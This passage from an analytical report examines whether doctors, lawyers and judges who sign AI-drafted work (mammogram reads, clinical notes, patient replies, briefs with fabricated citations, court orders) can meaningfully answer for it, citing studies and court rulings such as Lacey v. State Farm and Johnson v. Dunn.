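A radiologist who has the image can answer for her decision in a way that the referee, who had only a summary, could not. If a woman asks why nobody saw her cancer, the radiologist can look at the mammogram again and explain what she saw or missed, without having to repeat the AI's reasons. Another radiologist can examine the same image and disagree with her.

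Because she has the image, she also can't say that the evidence was missing from the file, though she may have other excuses. The knowledge condition concerns what she could reasonably have known. Whether a competent colleague would have found the cancer without AI is a fairer test of this than whether it was visible, because some cancers are visible only to someone who already knows where to look. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, the median reader working alone found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, so many of those cancers would pass this test.

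However, the same experienced readers missed most of them when the AI was switched on. If a radiologist searched the whole image and was misled as most of her colleagues would have been, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided how and when she would see the AI's marks. If she looked only at the marked areas, she is to blame in the ordinary way, because she had the rest of the image in front of her. The hospital can learn something about which cancers were visible by giving the mammogram, without the AI's marks, to several radiologists who do not know the outcome, mixed in with ordinary cases so that they do not expect a cancer.

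## Clinical notes, intake interviews and patient messages drafted by AI

A doctor who signs an AI's account of a conversation may have no source to check it against that is comparable to the scan a radiologist can look at again. She has her memory if she was in the room, but otherwise she may have only a transcript. When the AI also conducted the interview, it helped create the transcript as well as the case file, so the two can match perfectly and both omit an important symptom.

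### When the doctor was in the room

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the note for the medical record, and the doctor reviews and signs the draft. She is in a good position to check it because she heard the patient, saw how he moved and knows what she planned to do next. If he said his chest pain began on Sunday and the draft gives Tuesday, she may notice without looking anything up.

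Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, argue that the doctor's check of the draft is a fragile safeguard. The draft appears only after the consultation, so the doctor checks it from memory, perhaps at the end of a day in which she saw several similar patients. An AI scribe can also turn a tentative remark into a definite plan. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that they might stop his blood thinner before an operation, and the scribe writes that they will. The wording is close to what she said, so she may miss the change. The nurse who later acts on the note was not at the consultation and cannot tell that anything changed.

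Preston and colleagues add that doctors often do some of their thinking while they write. They organise what they heard, notice that two findings don't fit together and reconsider the diagnosis. A doctor who only edits a finished draft may skip that step, and a trainee may never learn it.

Review can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a language model's omissions may be harder to catch, because the text still reads smoothly, whereas speech recognition often produces a wrong word that looks wrong on the page.

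Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly for documents such as discharge summaries. These users said they checked an average of 70% of the drafts line by line. The true figure may be lower, because people probably overstate how carefully they check. Users who trusted the tools more tended to check less. Almost two thirds of the weekly users had come across an error that could have affected a patient.

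### An interview conducted by AI

In July 2025 Google researchers described a system called g-AMIE that interviews patients before any doctor is involved. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, modelled the arrangement on the way doctors supervise nurse practitioners. It has five steps:

1. The AI interviews the patient by text chat. It takes a medical history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to narrow the list down. At the end it summarises what it has learned and asks the patient to correct any mistakes.
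2. A separate AI agent screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice. When a patient asks whether her symptoms could mean cancer, the system tells her that it cannot discuss specific possibilities.
3. Another agent writes a structured note with the patient's own account, any measurements or test results, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient about the diagnosis and what to do next.
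4. A doctor opens a review screen with the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. She can edit the note and the message.
5. She either signs off the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The doctor can review the AI's draft hours after the interview, which is the main appeal for a busy clinic. She remains accountable for the decision and has the whole transcript beside the draft.

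Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. They ran each scenario three times, with the patient interviewed once by g-AMIE, once by an early-career primary care doctor, and once by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to avoid giving advice. Experienced doctors then reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview, and another group of doctors rated the quality of everything.

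The reviewing doctors sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. The raters also preferred the finished consultations that began with g-AMIE to those that began with a person. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took doctors about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text, though the figure for full consultations came from an earlier study.

The doctors' edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in only four of 60 scenarios, worsened it in 13 and left it about the same in 43. Some of this may be chance, since a very good first diagnosis has more room to get worse than better. The reviewers had no training in the task, and they and the raters may have disagreed about medicine. Even so, these results give little support to the claim that a doctor's review made the diagnoses safer.

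The reviewers did better when they could check the note against the transcript. g-AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details about as often as the human interviewers' notes did. In one case g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected such mistakes. Their edits also improved the follow-up plans but tended to make g-AMIE's choice of tests worse.

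### Questions the AI never asked

Each scenario came with ten "red flag" symptoms that the examiners thought worth asking about. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, so it missed three or four in a typical interview. Vedadi and colleagues would not expect even a very good clinician to cover most of the list, so the share it missed is not a failure rate. But each missed question may have had an answer that would have changed the diagnosis.

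Suppose a woman tells the AI that she has had back pain for a week. It asks how the pain started, whether it spreads down her leg and what she has taken for it. It does not ask about numbness around her groin or trouble passing urine, which can mean that something is pressing on the nerves at the base of her spine and that she needs urgent surgery. She has both but doesn't mention them because she doesn't connect them with her back. The AI summarises the interview accurately, she confirms the summary, and the note matches the transcript in every detail.

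A doctor who reads the transcript with her own list of questions in mind can see that this one wasn't asked, but she has to contact the patient to learn the answer. In the trial, reviewing doctors could do so only by requesting a follow-up consultation, and some said afterwards that they wanted more flexible ways to reach patients.

Whether she is to blame for signing depends on which question was left out. Any competent doctor would ask someone with back pain about numbness and bladder trouble, so she could reasonably have known that she was missing something. If few doctors would have thought of the omitted question, she has a much better excuse.

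The patient might not have been safer with a human interviewer. The two groups of clinicians in the trial covered only 40.0% and 51.7% of the red flags, though an unfamiliar rule and having to type instead of talk probably held them back. A doctor who meets the patient also learns things without asking, such as that the patient winces when sitting down. A text interview misses these signs whether a person or an AI conducts it.

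### Replies to patients' messages

Many patients now write to their doctors through online portals, and AI systems draft the replies. The doctor has the patient's message and medical record in front of her, but she may not have seen the patient for months.

Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which at least 65% of doctors missed each of four errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. The 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, and Medical Economics describes the four that contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and only five of the 20 doctors flagged the mistake. According to PcMED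 Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, one doctor corrected all four errors and the average doctor missed two thirds of them.

Of the 20 doctors, seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited, and at least 13 missed each error. So for every error, at least four doctors edited the draft but left the mistake in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of review would have credited those doctors with checking the draft. Afterwards, 90% of the participants said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

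Doctors may be more selective in real work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, so staff had to look past many unwanted drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low uptake in live pilots, and clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they used. These figures suggest that doctors reject many drafts, but don't measure how well they check the ones they keep.

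In July 2026 a team at Dartmouth presented a much larger study of how much editing such drafts need, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026). The team started with 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural American health system. They held some back for testing and had language models draft replies to the patient messages in them. An automated judge then compared each draft with what a clinician had written and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete.

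The best models would have reduced editing by an estimated 25% to 26%. The top commercial model's drafts covered 43% of what the clinician had written, but only 20% of the drafts' content was worth keeping. Using another clinician's reply as the draft would have reduced editing by just 24%. Much of the editing would come from differences between clinicians over what to say, so a hospital should not treat all of it as the correction of mistakes.

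The models also gave answers where clinicians asked questions. Models without special adaptation asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts and offered a medical assessment in 89%, compared with 36% and 34% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who reported constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. As with the back pain, a doctor who only checked whether the draft was reasonable might have sent it.

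According to Dartmouth's article, physicians may also spend longer editing drafts than they would need to write a reply, but the researchers have not yet measured this. Their estimate is based on clinicians editing each draft until it matches what they would have written. The doctors in Biro's study often did not do this, and a doctor who sends a draft unedited saves a lot of time.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

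A 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues tested how incorrect AI advice affects doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with some training in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors whose recommendations had no deliberate errors. Qazi and colleagues interpreted the difference as automation bias.

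Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu replied that this is the ordinary effect of false information. If a laboratory reports the wrong potassium level, a careful doctor will also make worse decisions, and nobody would call her biased towards laboratories. To show that the machine made the difference, a trial would need a group that received the same wrong advice from a colleague. The Strasbourg mammography experiment made that kind of comparison, and its readers were more willing to overrule the AI than a colleague. The trial that Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu were replying to also had no group working without advice, so some of the gap may exist because correct recommendations helped the other group.

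The reply is convincing about the cause but matters less for responsibility. A doctor cannot check a potassium level by thinking about it, whereas Qazi's doctors had the case in front of them and could test each recommendation against it. It is fair to expect doctors to resist a wrong opinion about evidence they can see more than a wrong fact they cannot check. How much more is a practical question, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests one possible remedy on 72 doctors.

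Physicians find it harder to resist wrong AI advice when it comes with evidence that appears to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model cited a source that supported its answer, physicians who had been wrong adopted a correct recommendation 77% of the time, up from 34%, but those who had been right resisted a wrong recommendation only 35% of the time, down from 92%. Explanations of the AI's output may not protect them either. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

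On balance, the physicians still benefited from the model because it was right often enough. But a citation persuades them whether the recommendation is good or bad, so it does little to help them tell the difference.

### Guidance that calls the note a draft

In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 English-language documents from regulators, governments and health systems. The 13 that dealt directly with AI scribes treat verification by the clinician as the central safeguard. Across the documents, AI-written text counts as provisional until a clinician has reviewed and authenticated it. Atiku calls this idea the "drafting fiction", a phrase the documents do not use.

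Calling an AI scribe's output a draft lets a hospital reassure patients that a doctor checks everything, a professional regulator hold that doctor responsible for the record, and a supplier describe its product as an aid. None of this is dishonest, because the output is a draft when it appears on the screen. But the doctor's signature turns it into the medical record whether she spent five minutes on it or five seconds, and nobody can tell from the note how long she took.

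Atiku's main criticism is that the guidance does not specify what adequate verification involves. Hospitals learn something about the product from safety assessments and supplier checks before they buy, but these steps do not give a doctor the time or information to find an omission in a particular note. That can create the oversight asymmetry described earlier.

*For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, with one draft for each, would spend 90 minutes editing. Her hospital should count that time before adding appointments to her clinic. Atiku recommends that guidance define a reasonable standard of verification and protect time for it.

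There is little reason to think that guidance telling doctors to be more careful would work. Preston and colleagues conclude from research in several industries that neither training nor accountability looks like a viable answer to over-reliance on automation. Stoiacovici and colleagues call verification a trainable behaviour, but their survey did not test any training. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, has also warned that human review is not always effective and consistent.

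The guidance makes the doctor who signed the note responsible for any mistake in it. But if she had 30 seconds to review the note and no recording to check it against, the patient's complaint about how the mistake happened should go to the hospital.

### When the AI diagnoses better than the doctor

All of this assumes that the doctor's judgement is worth adding. In October 2026 Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system reached the right diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

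Specialists usually handle cases as hard as the journal's, but the comparison included no specialists, according to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to real patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. But generalists do see cases like the emergency ones, and the gap on those was still 33 percentage points.

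Adding a doctor to such a system does not necessarily improve it. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. However, doctors using AI did not reliably beat the AI alone. An essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, which Medical Economics reported in August 2026, argues that physician oversight may make care worse where AI is consistently better. It cites a review of 52 studies that reached a similar conclusion about teams of doctors and AI. The essay's explanation is that experts tend to override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithm is more accurate, and that doctors who rely on AI may lose their own skill.

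The essay has a strong case if approval means diagnosing the patient again, because the system's better track record (83%, against 36% for a generalist) is a reason to defer to it. The g-AMIE trial also supports this case, since the reviewers' edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved.

The doctor can still contribute facts. In Microsoft's simulation, the AI could request a finding or test result and receive a reliable answer from the case file. Real patients forget which tablets they take, play down how much they drink and leave out embarrassing symptoms. An 83% success rate with accurate information doesn't measure how often the system would be right when a patient's answers are wrong or incomplete. A doctor who has known the patient for ten years may have good reason to doubt an answer that looks ordinary in the transcript.

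This also means that doctors have a strong reason to reject the AI's diagnosis when they know a relevant fact that it lacked. For example, a patient may have told the AI that he doesn't smoke, but the doctor can smell smoke on him. Merely favoring a different diagnosis, such as pneumonia, is a weak reason. A hospital could ask doctors who change a diagnosis to record which fact they are adding or correcting, and later compare those changes with the ones based on opinion alone.

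An accurate diagnosis does not settle some of the decisions. Two patients with the same cancer may want different treatments because one cares most about living longer and the other about staying out of hospital, so somebody has to find out what each patient wants. Somebody also has to check later whether the treatment is working, and this follow-up was the part of the plan that g-AMIE's reviewers improved.

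These contributions all depend on contact with the patient. A doctor who was in the room has had that contact, and one who knows the patient can draw on earlier visits. The reviewer of an AI interview has had no contact, so she can only judge the diagnosis, where she may add least. If a clinic wants her approval to protect patients, it would do better to give her their phone numbers and time to call, such as ten minutes for the woman with back pain.

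## Legal documents drafted by AI and signed by a lawyer or judge

A lawyer can check an AI-drafted brief more easily than a doctor can check an AI's interview with a patient she has never met. Courts publish their judgments, so the lawyer can look up most of the brief's citations within minutes. The law also defines what a lawyer promises by signing, while the guidance on medical notes mostly leaves this undefined for doctors. Lawyers have still filed many briefs that cite nonexistent cases, and sometimes one person used the AI and another signed.

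### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most papers that a lawyer files in an American federal civil case. By presenting a paper, she certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. She also certifies that its factual claims are supported by evidence, or probably will be after further investigation, and that she is not filing it to harass anyone or cause delay. She certifies all this to the best of her knowledge, after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances.

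Rule 11 sets an objective test. A lawyer who sincerely believes that a cited case exists still breaks the rule if a reasonable inquiry would have shown that it does not. The rule therefore contains a version of the knowledge condition, because compliance depends on what the signer could reasonably have found out.

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a lawyer had signed papers in his firm's name that included a forgery claim nobody had properly investigated. The US Supreme Court held that the trial judge could penalise only the lawyer and not the firm, reasoning that a signer cannot leave it to a trusted subordinate or partner to be satisfied that a paper is sound, because the signature represents that he has applied his own judgement. A 1993 rule amendment reversed the result, and courts now normally hold the firm jointly responsible. But the reasoning about the signer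 survived, and a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama quoted the opinion's phrase "personal, nondelegable responsibility" in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025).

The committee that drafted the 1983 version of the rule had been more lenient. It suggested in its notes that a court deciding whether an inquiry was reasonable may consider how much time the signer had and whether the signer depended on another lawyer. A signer who relied on a colleague can therefore cite that in her defence, though after *Pavelic* it will rarely be enough.

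English judges reached a similar position in *Ayinde* (2025). In one of its two cases, the client had done legal research with AI tools and his solicitor used it without checking. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even when somebody else did the research, just as they must when they rely on a trainee. It referred the solicitor to his regulator. Rule 11 starts from the person who presents the paper, but the English court also warned heads of chambers and managing partners that judges would ask in future cases what practical measures they had taken.

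The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) covers managers and supervisors in the United States. It says managers should set clear policies on how staff may use generative AI, and supervisors should make reasonable efforts, including training, to see that lawyers and other staff use it in line with their professional duties. The opinion is advisory, and the amount of checking it calls for depends on the tool and the task. A firm that follows all its recommendations can still file documents that cite invented cases.

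### When one lawyer used the AI and another signed

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first widely reported case of this kind. One New York lawyer used judgments that ChatGPT had invented, and a colleague signed the brief without checking them. In two 2025 rulings, courts examined this division of labour much more closely.

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), two law firms represented the plaintiff in an insurance dispute. Trent Copeland, a lawyer at Ellis George, used several AI tools to produce an outline for a brief and sent it to K&L Gates, whose lawyers incorporated it into the brief they filed. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know he had used AI and did not ask. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

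Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge appointed by the court to handle the dispute, could not find two of the cases and emailed the lawyers. Later that day K&L Gates thanked him for catching them and sent a new version that omitted those two but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. Wilner learned about the AI only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves. He struck out the briefs, refused the plaintiff the documents she wanted and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He did not penalise any individual lawyer, because he accepted their apologies and regarded the affair as a "collective debacle".

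Copeland was at fault for using unverified material and for passing it on without a warning. The K&L Gates lawyers could say at first that a colleague had misled them, though they should have checked his research anyway. After Wilner's email they no longer had that excuse, because two missing cases were a good reason to look up the other 25. Wilner thought this second filing was perhaps the worst part. The client lost her motion although she had done nothing wrong. Wilner had found the brief persuasive before he looked up the cases, and wrote that he had almost put the invented material into an order.

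In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the person who used the AI outranked the person who signed. William Cranford drafted two motions for the former head of Alabama's prison system and sent them to his supervisors at the law firm Butler Snow. One supervisor, Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added the results without looking them up. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, signed the motions electronically and filed them. He did not know Reeves had used ChatGPT, and he did not usually check citations from his supervisors. The head of the group, William Lunsford, let his name appear on both motions. He left one unread. He scanned the other, looking mainly at the facts and headings, and approved it within about fifteen minutes.

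Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. She also required them to give a copy of her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every case they had pending. She released two other lawyers whose names were on the motions because they had played no part in them. Cranford had added one of those names by mistake. Lunsford's position was different because he was in charge and had allowed his group to use his name.

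The judge had some trouble finding a rule to apply. Rule 11 does not cover motions about discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence, and she concluded that the separate rules for discovery did not cover false statements of law. Alabama's ethics rule on candour forbids only *knowing* falsehoods, so it does not cover lawyers who make false statements because they did not check their citations, as happened with all three lawyers here. She relied instead on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or something equivalent, and held that making no effort to check was equivalent.

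Lunsford said that in more than ten years he had never known Reeves to add any other citation without validating it. Judge Manasco was not persuaded, because Lunsford had never checked. But Lunsford may well have been right about Reeves. Butler Snow paid an outside firm to review the group's work, and 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented cases. On Hardwig's account, a colleague with that record deserves a good deal of trust.

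The judge's answer still seems correct. In her view, even a spot check would have exposed the five false citations. A good record is a poor reason to skip a check that takes ten minutes, though it would be a strong one if the check took a week. Reeves had also earned his record while taking his citations from earlier briefs and research databases, so it was no guide to his work once he switched to ChatGPT. His colleagues could not tell from the draft that he had switched.

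Judge Manasco did not penalize Butler Snow, although the firms in *Lacey* paid. Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about AI research since June 2023 and required written permission for it, a policy Reeves ignored. She found that the firm had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct. She thought the three lawyers deserved more than a fine, partly because the modest fines other courts had imposed were plainly not preventing it. She noted that some of those courts had also sanctioned lawyers who did not know about the AI, including some who had not seen the motion before it was filed under their names.

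In a more recent and gentler Delaware ruling, a magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over AI-invented authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third was the local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway. He was still answerable, but the court seems to have thought him less to blame. Whether that was generous depends on what else he could have done. A lawyer can refuse to sign a brief he has had no time to check, but if the deadline is that evening, refusing may harm his client.

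### Orders issued in a judge's name

Judges also sign work that others have prepared, and in the summer of 2025 two of them withdrew orders that their staff had drafted with AI. In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT to research a securities case against CorMedix. Neals (2025), the judge in the case, explained in a letter that the intern had told nobody and that his chambers prohibited such use of ChatGPT. His chambers released an early draft of the order on 30 June, before the usual review. It contained invented quotations, some attributed to the defendants. He withdrew it after the defence lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July.

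In Mississippi, a law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order that temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. The judge, Wingate (2025), gave much the same account as the other judge, saying that his chambers had docketed an early draft by mistake. Both judges' letters contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." Neither judge explained who had released the draft or whether he had read it himself. Wingate also did not make clear whether he had known beforehand that the clerk was using Perplexity.

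Neals called the episode "unforeseeable", which is hard to accept because his own policy banned exactly what the intern did. But he had given his staff that policy only verbally, and he has since put it in writing. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft before it reaches him, with a printout of each cited case attached to the final version. This is a good precaution because it works whether or not the drafter admits to using AI. In *Lacey*, *Johnson* and the CorMedix case, the people who signed the work did not know that AI had been involved.

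Wingate's explanation that a draft was released too early does not explain an error that remained in the corrected order, which his chambers issued after the state's lawyers had complained. As Robinson reported in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (2026), an appeals court found that the corrected order also cited a case that did not exist. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned that citation in July 2025. K&L Gates made the same mistake when it fixed only what Wilner had pointed out.

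The original order named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases that are not in it, and relied on declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. On 22 October 2026, the appeals court vacated a later injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge. It relied on both these inventions and what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court decisions. One of the three judges joined only the final paragraph, and the court imposed no sanction on Wingate. Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). The teachers and students who had won the injunction lost it, much as the plaintiff in *Lacey* lost her motion.

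A lawyer in this position has to explain herself to a judge, but litigants generally cannot question a judge about how he prepared an order. In the last of the *Morgan* cases, the Supreme Court compared the Secretary of Agriculture to a judge when it protected him from such questions. Neals and Wingate gave their accounts because Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to ask for them. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he argues that a judge cannot blame an intern, just as a lawyer cannot blame a paralegal. He adds that both judges' errors came to light because the parties had capable lawyers, and that a poor or unrepresented litigant might never have discovered them.

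The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) has since described interim guidance that holds both the people who use AI and those who approve its use accountable for the work. A model policy from California Courts (2025) similarly makes court materials the responsibility of whoever "uses or authorizes them". These rules prevent each person from shifting responsibility to the other, but they do not specify how much of a clerk's draft a judge should check. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) predicts that some judges who delegate heavily will not check. It advises anyone who loses a case to look up the citations in the ruling, which costs less than an appeal.

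### Counting the cases

Appeals courts have become stricter in 2026. In February the Fifth Circuit (2026) published an opinion about a lawyer whose reply brief contained AI fabrications. Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026) reports 21 errors and says the court also punished her for evasive answers. In July the Eleventh Circuit struck out parts of a reply brief in *Parnell v. Florida Department of Corrections* (2026), awarded the other side its fees for exposing the problem, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. A New York judge went further by ending a case over false citations and ordering the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

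Counts of such cases usually come from the AI Hallucination Cases database, which *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) credits to the French lawyer Damien Charlotin. By late 2025 it listed several hundred decisions from around the world, and courts have continued to issue more. The United States has no official count. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told the Senate that it did not systematically track incidents involving AI, and that it collected data on sanctions against lawyers only in bankruptcy cases.

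The database shows that the problem is common enough to need a rule, but not how often AI-drafted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers draft with AI. If the number of known incidents doubles while AI-drafted filings quadruple, the rate has halved. An incident is also counted only if somebody looks up the citation, tells the court and persuades the judge to write about it. An opponent who settles, or who cannot afford a lawyer, may do none of this.

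Many entries in the database concern people who represented themselves, so the total does not measure how lawyers behave. It also does not show how often one person used the AI and another signed the document. Finding that out would require reading each ruling. Most importantly for an approver, the database collects the kind of error that is easiest to prove.

### Cheap checks and costly ones

A signer can check that a cited case exists by typing its reference into a legal database, and can then search the judgment for the quotation. If this takes two minutes per citation, the 27 citations in *Lacey* would have taken 54 minutes. Checking that each case supports the point for which the brief cites it takes longer, because the signer has to read the relevant passage in context. At 15 minutes per citation, this would take nearly seven hours, which is still manageable for an important brief.

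Checking whether the AI left something out takes the most work. Suppose a brief for a dismissed worker cites six real cases accurately, but the AI missed a judgment from last year in which the same court took a narrower view. Checking the six citations won't reveal the omission. A citator, a tool that lists later judgments discussing a given case, will reveal it if the new judgment mentions one of the six. If the new judgment belongs to a separate line of cases, the signer has to redo the research from the beginning, and nothing in the brief indicates that she needs to.

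Professional rules are also weaker when the AI system leaves out a relevant case. Under the American Bar Association's model rule, a lawyer must tell the court about binding authority directly against her client if the other side has not cited it, but only if she knows of it. A lawyer who relies on an AI system's research may not know. She can still be incompetent for failing to look, but incompetence is harder to prove from a missed case than from an invented one, because careful lawyers also miss cases, while an invented citation is almost conclusive evidence that nobody looked it up.

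Courts normally rely on the opposing side to point out what a brief leaves out. This works less well if the opponent has no lawyer, or if both sides use similar tools and so miss the same ruling. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a case in which the judge removed lawyers on both sides for using AI. When a judge's own chambers drafts an order, no opposing party checks it before it is issued.

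Software can already do much of the routine checking, and both Neals and Wingate had citation tools that their staff failed to use on the drafts. If firms run such tools on everything they file, invented cases should become rare. Signers should not take that as proof that AI-drafted briefs are sound, because the tools do not detect omissions. A firm that wants its lawyers to answer for omissions has to give them time for independent research, at least on the points that will decide the case.

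### Certifying a search of 900,000 documents

Sometimes nobody can check for every omission, but a lawyer can estimate how many there might be. In American litigation each side asks the other for relevant documents, and a large company may have a million emails to search. Suppose an AI system sorts them, keeps 100,000 for the lawyers and discards 900,000 as irrelevant. Nobody will read all the discarded emails, so a lawyer reads a random sample of 1,500 and finds none that is relevant.

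She cannot conclude that the pile contains no relevant documents. If 0.2% of them were relevant, the chance that a random sample of 1,500 would contain none is 0.998 to the power of 1,500, or about 5%. With any higher share, an empty sample would be less likely. Statisticians therefore treat 0.2% as the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence. When a sample contains no relevant documents, dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the same limit, here 3/1,500, or 0.2%. In a pile of 900,000 documents, up to 1,800 relevant ones could be lost.

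The AI could have missed anywhere from zero to 1,800 relevant documents. Whether missing 1,800 would be serious depends on how many it found. If the lawyers identify 16,200 relevant documents among those the AI kept, the search found at least 90% of the total, at the same level of confidence. If they identify only 1,800, it may have missed half.

The calculation also assumes that the lawyer recognises every relevant document she reads. If she notices only 80% of them, the limit rises to about 2,250. The limit applies only to the search she sampled, so if the vendor changes the system's instructions afterwards, she needs a new sample.

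A sample doesn't measure how important the missed documents are. One email in which a manager admits to the fraud could matter more than all the other documents put together. If that email is in the discarded pile, it has a one in 600 chance of being among the 1,500 sampled. Reading ten times as many documents would cut the limit from 1,800 to 180, but the chance of finding the email would still be only one in 60. It makes more sense to search the pile directly for the people, dates and phrases that matter most, and to read everything the managers sent in the week of the disputed sale.

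Rule 26(g) governs the signature on a response to a document request and requires a reasonable inquiry, but not perfection. Similarly, under Opinion 512, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize long contracts need not read every contract if the lawyer has tested the tool by comparing its summaries of a smaller set with the contracts themselves and found them accurate.

On this evidence the lawyer can honestly certify that she made a reasonable search, if she also chose the system with care and ran the targeted searches. She cannot certify that she produced every relevant document or reviewed the million emails. She can state that she read a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and found none relevant, and that at 95% confidence no more than about 1,800 relevant documents remain among those discarded. She is then vouching for a process and giving evidence to support it. The other side can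 argue that 1,800 is too many and ask the judge to order a larger sample, which it could not do if she had only signed that the production was complete.

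## When the law treats an approval as a human decision

The rules on court filings treat the signer as having made a decision and deal with how carefully she made it. Laws on automated decisions deal first with whether a person made the decision at all. People often have extra rights when a machine decides about them, such as a right to an explanation or a fresh review. An organisation may not have to provide those rights if it can show that a person approved the decision, so courts and regulators have had to work out which approvals count as human decisions.

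### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which normally let the person give their side, contest the result and have a human step in.

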